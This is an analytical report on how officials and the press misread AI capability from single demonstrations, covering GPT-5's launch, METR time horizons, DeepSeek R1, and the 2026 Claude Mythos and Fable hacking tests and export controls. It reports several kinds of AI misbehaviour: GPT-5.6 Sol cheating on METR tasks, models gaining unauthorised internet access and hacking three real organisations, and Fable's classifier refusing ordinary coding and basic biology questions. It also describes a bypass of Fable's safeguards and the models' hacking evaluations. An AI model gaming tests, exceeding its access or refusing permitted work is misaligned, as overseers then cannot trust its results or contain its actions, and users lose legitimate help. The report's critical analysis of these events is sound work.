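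GPT-5 was not a much bigger model. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* calls it a refinement that OpenAI would once have named something like GPT-4.5, and suggests that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, deserved the name GPT-5 more.

The launch went badly. Some charts in OpenAI's broadcast had bars whose heights did not match the numbers on them. GPT-5 was several models under one name, and a program called a router decided whether a fast, cheap model or a slower, more capable one would answer each question. The router malfunctioned, and many people got the weaker model without knowing it. OpenAI had also withdrawn its older models without warning. Altman conceded that the company had "totally screwed up some things".

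Anyone who tried GPT-5 that day and found it dull had therefore tested an unknown mixture of models. New Scientist nevertheless said GPT-5's modest gains suggested AI progress was slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". The newspaper quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, as saying it made sense for people to focus more on applications than on abstract ideas like AGI. It left out his next sentence, in which he said these technologies were "still proceeding very rapidly". According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, the newspaper added that sentence after he complained.

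### What Sacks and Krishnan said

David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's special adviser on AI and crypto, posted a long statement on X on 9 August, two days after the launch (Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* has the main passages). "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote, referring to the prediction of a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence.

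Sacks's argument, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces in full, was about the whole field and never named GPT-5. He said that the leading models were clustering around similar benchmark scores, and that companies kept overtaking one another, which should be impossible once one of them has taken off. He also said that models were specialising in coding, mathematics or personality, when a take-off should have produced one that knew everything.

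He called the result a "Goldilocks" situation. Five large American companies were competing, so no single one held all the power, and he feared an alliance between one dominant company and the state more than he feared a rogue machine. He said open-source models offered 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost. Because people still had to set the goals, supply the context and check the output, he considered predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". He acknowledged that all this could change and praised the "strong improvement" in the models.

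This argument is more careful than the headlines, and part of it holds up. Close competition is good evidence that no company had pulled away by August 2025, but rivals can stay close together while all of them progress faster. It is also weak evidence about what happens later, because a take-off would begin only when AI could do much of the work of AI research. Until then, people who expected a take-off and people who didn't would both expect rivals to trade places. The job forecast has a similar weakness, because it treats the help models needed from people in 2025 as a guide to the help they would need later. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, pointed to a survey that linked many of that July's layoffs to AI and "technological updates", though one month of layoffs is weak evidence too.

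Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, went further, writing within about a month of the launch that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Whether he was right depends on what he meant by imminent. GPT-5 was reasonable evidence against AGI arriving within a few months, since OpenAI would hardly have given its most famous name to a modest model if AGI were almost ready, but one launch could prove very little about the next several years. GPT-5 also wasn't OpenAI's best model. In July the company had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad with a different model, which was not yet on sale.

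### How METR measures progress

The most widely used measure of AI progress at the time came from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of the times of those who succeed. It then gives the model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the time a person needs and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the curve for the chance of success has the form

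$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the chance is one half.

GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and it reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Those two figures imply a gentle slope, with a $\beta$ of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of tasks that take a person eight hours and fail about 6% of those that take five minutes.

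The average also hides wide variation between tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An official who saw a demonstration of one such task could have formed a very different impression of GPT-5 depending on the task and the attempt.

The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for how long a model can work alone. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do any two hours of office work, because the test tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and the human times are for someone new to the project.

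### Where GPT-5 fell on the trend

METR estimated the horizons below. The first two are from Obsolete, the mid-2025 ones are from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the last three are from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and The Decoder.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min |
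| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

GPT-5 beat Grok 4, a month-old rival model, by about 25%, and GPT-4 by a factor of 27. Most reviewers had the comparison with Grok 4 in mind, because companies had released a series of intermediate models since GPT-4 and people had got used to each of them. Few such models had come between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that releasing AI in steps would give institutions time to adjust, but the steps had become so small that people stopped noticing how much progress they added up to.

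Obsolete concedes a "relative slowdown", because GPT-4's horizon was 33 times GPT-3's. But that gain took 34 months, while the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 29. The horizon doubled about every 6.7 months in the first period and about every 6.1 months in the second.

The trend is harder to measure over shorter periods. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3. In that time, the horizon would grow by 45% at the slower rate and 79% at the faster one, and it actually grew by 49%. However, horizon estimates are too rough to tell the two rates apart from a single pair of models. For OpenAI's next model that autumn, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR (2025) said only that recent progress may have been even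 faster than the long-term trend.

GPT-5 did give some people a good reason to change their minds. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by August, and it hadn't happened. One reader of tdo's post compared GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80% success with *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of explosive progress, whose curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. The sensible conclusion for anyone who had believed such forecasts was that progress was fast and fairly steady, not that it had stalled.

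New Scientist's case for a slowdown rested partly on saturated benchmarks, tests on which the top systems score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Its reporter told Obsolete that on HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 had scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. No model could have gained more than 33 points over GPT-4, so the second gain had to be smaller than the first, but GPT-5 still eliminated four-fifths of the remaining errors. On SWE-Bench Verified, a harder test that was not yet saturated, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

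The time horizon measure also has problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 covered nearly all of that easier range, so the 27-fold gain probably overstates GPT-5's improvement. The week after the launch, Transformer also reported a METR study in which AI agents often wrote working code that nobody could use without further cleanup.

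### What the newest figures show

Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released six months after GPT-5, scored well above it, which suggests that progress had not stalled in August 2025. Its estimated time horizon of 12 hours is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the bottom of that interval is more than twice GPT-5's figure. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

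After that, models became too capable for METR's tests to measure well. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more, so METR considers measurements in that range unreliable. Cheating also made the results harder to interpret. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tasks more often than any public model it had tested in the same way, and the model's horizon was either 11 or 270 hours, depending on how those attempts were counted.

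METR published a new version of its task set, with much longer tasks, in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

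In the same update, the models did much less well on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in a year the best models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations.

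Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even the software figures badly overstate what AI does in real jobs. Using data that OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and Google released about their own staff's work, he finds that horizons at 80% success are 33 to 41 times shorter than estimates based on METR's tasks. The comparison is indirect because he had to infer the METR figures from a composite index of benchmarks, and some of the tasks that employees gave the models may have been impossible. But OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. So Sacks's point that AI needs context and checking still has some force, even though the forecasts he mocked have gained support.

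In those forecasts, a take-off starts when AI speeds up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that this has begun. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't properly check this because Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

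### DeepSeek's R1, the opposite mistake

The release of a single model, R1, had produced the opposite reaction in January 2025, seven months before GPT-5. R1, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, works through a problem in steps before answering. Technology shares lost about a trillion dollars in value, and many people concluded that China had caught up with the United States or overtaken it.

R1 was a good model, but it was behind the best American ones. OpenAI had announced o3 the month before, with gains of more than ten percentage points on some of the hardest tests in mathematics, programming and science. The few million dollars quoted as R1's cost covered only the final training runs, not the research and failed experiments behind them. If DeepSeek had held a general lead, its next model should have shown it too. Instead, that model was reportedly delayed because the company tried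 to train it on Chinese-made Huawei chips at the authorities' urging, ran into trouble and went back to chips from the American company Nvidia.

R1 caused panic although it trailed its rivals, and GPT-5 disappointed people despite having the longest time horizon of any model METR had measured. People judged each model against their expectations, which were low for a Chinese start-up and high for anything called GPT-5. Those expectations were not a sound baseline for measuring capability. R1 did justify the narrower conclusion that a Chinese laboratory could get fairly close to the frontier, and an official could reasonably worry about that.

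### Did the launch change policy?

Transformer predicted that policymakers would pick up the idea that AI progress was slowing, and that preparing for advanced AI would seem less urgent. Some evidence suggests the idea reached them. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, remarked on how widely talk of GPT-5 as "a failure" had already spread in Washington. Evidence that the launch caused any particular decision is harder to find.

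The usual candidate for a policy change influenced by GPT-5's reception is the decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China, which the government had blocked. Obsolete notes that Trump allowed the sales shortly after Sacks's post. But Nvidia had announced in mid-July, about three weeks before GPT-5's release, that the government would let it sell the H20 again. The August decision was a deal under which Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of the revenue from their chip sales to China. According to Transformer, White House technology staff did not vet that deal, so their opinion of GPT-5 is unlikely to have been behind it.

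The administration's general direction also predated the launch. It had published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, and Sacks had been arguing for months that America should win by getting the world to use its chips and models. The best contrary evidence is a think-tank researcher's comment to the Financial Times that this approach to exports probably came from a different view of how likely a sudden take-off was. The researcher may well be right about that belief, but the comment is an outsider's guess and doesn't show that GPT-5 was the source of the belief. The launch more probably gave Sacks and Krishnan a convenient argument for a policy they already favoured, and made it harder for their opponents to get a hearing.

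By the summer of 2026 the government was acting quite differently. The Decoder mentions in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that Washington was blocking Anthropic's Mythos 5, a few months after an earlier Mythos model's skill at hacking had alarmed officials. But a government can block a model for its hacking skill without believing that AGI is near, so we can't tell from the block whether Sacks or Krishnan had changed their minds.

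## Claude Mythos and Fable: hacking demonstrations and government action in 2026

Eight months after two White House advisers dismissed forecasts of far more powerful AI, the US government called in the heads of the largest American banks to discuss Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had built and considered too good at hacking to sell to the public. Independent tests confirmed the model's hacking skill. Officials also had to judge, with much less evidence, what that skill meant for banks and water supplies and whether the safeguards on a public version would hold.

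### Mythos Preview and the bank chiefs

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their own software before attackers had anything similar. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports 12 launch partners, all American technology or financial firms, and about 40 more US software companies that joined soon afterwards.

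On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury. They wanted the banks to know about the risk from Mythos and similar models and take precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. The meeting came at short notice, but most of the chief executives were already in Washington for other meetings, Reuters reported.

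Bloomberg pointed out that none of the examples Anthropic published concerned a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser flaw that let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Bessent and Powell may have known more, since Anthropic had briefed US officials before the announcement. Even without private information, they had good reason to warn the banks, which use the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else. A warning is also an easy precaution, even for officials who don't believe that Mythos could rob a bank.

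Other officials were soon worried too. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major lenders on 10 April. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Reuters, quoted in GARP, 2026). At the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, policymakers had "far more questions than answers" about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026). Few of them could try the model to find answers, because Anthropic controlled who could use it.

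### The demonstration to the Homeland Security Committee

Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, told Punchbowl News in late June that Anthropic had demonstrated Mythos to his committee behind closed doors. The company instructed Mythos to look for a security flaw at a bank and drain customers' money, "and then it went and did it", he said, as quoted in Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after 'closed-door demo' of new tech* (2026). Mythos could also find and fix the flaw. Garbarino called the demonstration "scary".

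The public reports leave out almost everything an outsider would need to interpret this demonstration. They don't identify the system, which could have been a copy of a real bank's software or a mock-up that Anthropic built with a flaw in it. They don't mention its defences, such as fraud monitoring, limits on transfers or staff watching for intruders. They also omit how many attempts Anthropic made, whether the model started outside the bank's network or already had access to it, and what help people gave. They include no baseline, and a weaker model or a competent human tester might have emptied the same bank accounts. Anthropic may have told the committee some of these details in private, and all of them would fit on a single page.

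The defences are probably the most important omission, because they determine how often an attacker can try again. Suppose an attack works 30% of the time. An attacker who can try ten times has a $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$ chance of succeeding at least once. If the bank locks the attacker out after the first failure, the chance stays at 30%, and good defences would also make each attempt less likely to succeed.

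Garbarino also warned that people with such a model could, from their own homes, turn off a gas pipeline or raise the amount of chlorine in a community's water. These attacks may require different skills from breaking into a bank, because the attacker has to understand and control industrial equipment. A bank demonstration is weak evidence that a model can do that.

Raw Story went further than Garbarino, reporting that Anthropic had also demonstrated "far more nefarious uses" of its technology. Its headline mentioned a plan to kidnap a lawmaker. The Punchbowl passage that Raw Story quoted attributed the plan only to "one unspecified model".

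Garbarino's policy conclusions were more modest than his fears. "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is," he said (The News International, *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model*, 2026). He praised an executive order on AI and cyber threats that President Trump had signed that month, and he backed a proposed federal framework for regulating AI. He also wanted defenders to have the technology, saying, "We need access to these frontier models to be able to protect our systems" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed*, 2026). A lawmaker could reasonably hold all these views without knowing whose bank it was, but he would need to find out before deciding how urgently real banks had to act or which of their defences to strengthen.

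### Simulated attacks in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had published much more informative results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

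Each of these challenges tests a few skills in isolation, but a real attack requires many steps in sequence. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network takes 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

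These results could give audiences two very different impressions, both accurate but incomplete. An audience that saw one of the three complete takeovers and then watched Opus 4.6 fail would think Mythos could do something entirely new, while one that heard only the averages would think it was somewhat better than the model before it. Ten attempts is also a small sample. At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

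AISI concluded from the takeovers that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had got it inside. Its testers had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The simulated company had no security staff fighting back and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, which a large bank's network presumably is. The model was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing, so an attacker with more computing power might do better.

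AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", involves the technology that controls industrial equipment, which made it the test closest to Garbarino's fears about pipelines and water. Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the simulation. AISI was right to be cautious, as it later reported that Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

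The improvement probably came from testing a stronger version. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that testers had used two models called Mythos Preview, an early version from inside Anthropic and the version that Glasswing partners received in April. The early version was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so people who saw little difference between the two companies' models were often right about the version they had in mind. An official who read only the first Cooling Tower result would have underestimated the model that Anthropic gave its partners.

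### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Anthropic had claimed a leap in finding software flaws and in exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack, for example by finding the exact input that makes a program run the attacker's code. An attacker needs both skills. Epoch AI examined the public evidence for the two skills and reached a different conclusion about each.

To measure exploit development, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test this skill directly, into one index. One of them, ExploitBench, describes 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and scores models on how much control they gain by using them. On the index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

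Seven months is a large jump, but it also limits how much time officials could gain by holding back one model. If the trend had continued, some model would have reached the same level around November 2026, with an uncertainty range of July 2026 to May 2027. Banks therefore had to prepare for attackers with this skill whatever Anthropic did with Mythos. Project Glasswing made sense as a way to use those months.

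Even at this level, the models' hacking was unreliable. On CyScenarioBench, which tests attacks from start to finish, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of attempts and its successor, Mythos 5, in 36.7%. Opus 4.8, a less specialised Anthropic model, succeeded in 16.6%.

The evidence that Mythos was much better at finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded each month. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after the organisations in Glasswing got Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI had a similar programme. Companies that search much harder will find more flaws with any competent tool. No public study had separated the model's skill from the extra spending by testing an older model with the same budget and software.

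The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, could roughly compare Mythos Preview with earlier AI tools because they had already checked their code with several of them. Curl is also among the most heavily audited software in the world. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems to any more advanced degree than earlier tools had. AISLE, a security start-up, said that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos.

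Neither result is conclusive. Earlier tools may have left almost nothing to find in curl, in which case even a far better model would have scored about the same, as on a saturated benchmark. And recognising a flaw is usually easier than finding it in a large program without being told where to look.

Several companies in Project Glasswing were much more impressed than curl's maintainer. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Amazon's cloud business said it was better than earlier models and had helped strengthen some of the company's best-tested code. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but it was referring to OpenAI's models as well as Mythos, so its result is little help in comparing them. These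 companies knew their software well and had good reason to check the results carefully, though none published a controlled comparison.

Epoch AI's explanation reconciles most of this evidence. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, but people had to spend a lot of time checking whether each reported flaw was real and mattered. Mythos Preview can often prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and Palo Alto Networks reported that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix first. Its skill at exploiting flaws may have made it more useful to people looking for them, even if it was not much better at finding them.

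An official who heard only that Mythos was a leap in hacking would have missed this difference. If the main change is that attackers can use known flaws faster, the most urgent response is to install patches sooner. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion for a scenario in which everyone could use such models. AISI likewise recommended familiar precautions such as regular updates and strict control over who can log in.

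### Evidence from real networks

Later reports suggested that the skill extended beyond simulations. In June, Axios relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, use Mythos for offensive operations. The NSA would be unlikely to use a model that could defeat only simplified test networks, though the report gave no success rates.

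On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet on three occasions and hacked three real organisations, the first in April. A letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office (2026) identifies Mythos 5 as one of the models involved. Another was the older and weaker Opus 4.7. The incidents showed that AI models could break into real systems without anyone directing them to those targets, and that some organisations were so poorly defended that a model weaker than Mythos 5 could break in.

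### Fable 5 goes offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same system. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to block access to its hacking skills. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way to bypass those safeguards and obtain information about software flaws.

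Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan, who cite two people familiar with Amazon. The officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

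On Friday 12 June the government called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. Anthropic didn't, and soon after 5 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

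### The government's account and Amazon's

David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, was the government's main public defender. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his account. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the barrier between Fable and the unrestricted skills of Mythos, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the government acted "reluctantly". Anthropic had itself described Mythos as dangerous, and Sacks argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

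Officials had shown Amazon's findings to the NSA and felt they had "proof", according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who said the government had spent hours "begging them" to cooperate and that export controls were a last resort.

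In his letter, Lutnick gave the broader reason that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the same department, was responsible for such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

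Amazon said little publicly. A spokesperson told reporters that governments often asked the company for advice on security risks and that it didn't discuss the details. Whether the government had asked Amazon to test Fable is unclear, though one unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for feedback on the model. People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had told Bessent he was worried about the hacking skills of all the leading models, including those of other companies. If so, Jassy had used Fable as an example of a general problem, but the government treated it as a problem with one company.

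Other motives may have contributed. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Semafor cited unnamed sources who said officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this in their conversations about the bypass. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency controls even before Fable's release, after a dispute over which foreign organisations could use Mythos. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon in a separate dispute over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied any connection.

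The bypass of Fable's safeguards can't fully explain the order, because the order also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had designed Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards and offered it only to organisations it trusted, so the bypass gave no new information about that model. Lutnick's fear of foreign military use fits the order better.

### Anthropic's reply and the missing baseline

Anthropic answered within hours. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that Anthropic had seen the bypass reveal only a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. After further tests, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had identified the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could use a flaw, and all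 eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model.

Anthropic stood to lose a great deal of money from the order and had chosen and run these comparisons itself, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's report that she got from Anthropic and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, though probably few of them had read the report.

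Both sides accepted that the underlying model was exceptionally good at hacking and that Amazon had got past a safeguard. They disagreed about how much the bypass would help an attacker. Settling that requires a comparison with what other models can do. The bypass added almost nothing to the danger if a criminal could get the same result from a free model, but it gave criminals a new capability if no other model could produce it.

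One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. The official was comparing the models' full abilities, and Epoch AI's index, published the day before the order, supports that comparison. Anthropic, by contrast, compared only the results obtained through the bypass. Mythos-class models could therefore be far ahead of every rival even if the results in Amazon's report were ordinary.

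The best argument for the government is that a small breach may lead to a larger one. Even a breach that does no harm shows that a breach is possible. Amazon's researchers had needed only two days, and officials couldn't know what a hostile intelligence service would find in two months. Anthropic's comparison shows that the demonstrated results were harmless, but it doesn't rule out that the same technique could have produced something worse.

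Anthropic's safeguards use smaller AI systems called classifiers, which check what users ask and what the model produces, and block anything that looks like hacking. Anthropic had deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. It answered that Amazon had only unlocked responses within this margin, not the dangerous abilities the classifiers were meant to block. Anthropic distinguished such minor bypasses from narrow ones, which release a single harmful ability, and "universal" ones, which release a whole class of them. Outside testers, including the US government and AISI, had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and nobody had found a universal bypass.

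Amazon's report could do little to settle which side was right. Herrera and Nolan write that many AI security experts believe every current model has some bypass and that nobody knows how to prevent this. If so, skilled researchers would very probably have found a minor one whether Fable's other defences were strong or weak. Officials would have learned far more from an attempt to use the same technique to get output that only a Mythos-class model could produce. Success would have justified the alarm, and repeated failures would have supported Anthropic. The government has not said publicly whether anyone tried this before the order.

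Officials might still defend a pause by saying that they had to decide before such tests were finished. A short suspension would do far less harm than a successful attack on the financial system. But the argument for caution was stronger for suspending Fable alone, because suspending Mythos 5 as well took it away from organisations that were using it to repair their software. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

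### The return on 30 June

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked the Commerce Department for its technical evaluations and its conditions for restoring access, according to Rep. Liccardo's office in *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable was back on sale the next day. He cited an evaluation of the risks they "now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

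Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think this of the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with the order. But CAISI may have reached that view only after 12 June, and strong safeguards can still have a flaw that needs fixing.

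Both sides could claim to have been right. The government got the fix it had asked for and promises of earlier access to new models and more joint testing. Anthropic never conceded that the bypass had been dangerous. Officials didn't explain which change had satisfied them, and Sen. Gillibrand's office, in *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), complained that the two sides had negotiated "outside of public view". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials concluded that the original risk was small or that Anthropic had removed a large one.

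The new classifier more often misclassified ordinary programming as hacking, and Fable then passed the work to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained that coding had become more restricted and that the model refused to answer basic biology questions. If Anthropic's comparison was right, these restrictions were meant to block information that customers could get from other models.

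By then the government was judging other companies' models against Mythos. Axios reported that in late June Lutnick told OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to government-approved partners, because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. In *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, Swift (2026) reports that Kessler described the restrictions on Anthropic as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. Such a standard would have to specify which skill it covers, since Mythos Preview was clearly ahead in exploiting flaws, but its lead in finding them was doubtful.

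Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The draft has four criteria: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The first criterion is a baseline test. A low score would have supported Anthropic's side of the June dispute, so the companies have an interest in how the scale treats it. But the test is quick enough that Anthropic had run a first version by the evening the order arrived, and a government laboratory with access to the same public models could have checked the result within days.

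## What the cases share and what experiments say about why people misjudge

In each of the six cases, someone drew a broad conclusion from a narrow performance. The cases differ in what the performance lacked, whether people expected too much or too little, and how much it affected what officials did.

| Case | What the audience saw | Main gaps | Direction of the error | What officials did | Evidence that it mattered |
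|---|---|---|---|---|---|
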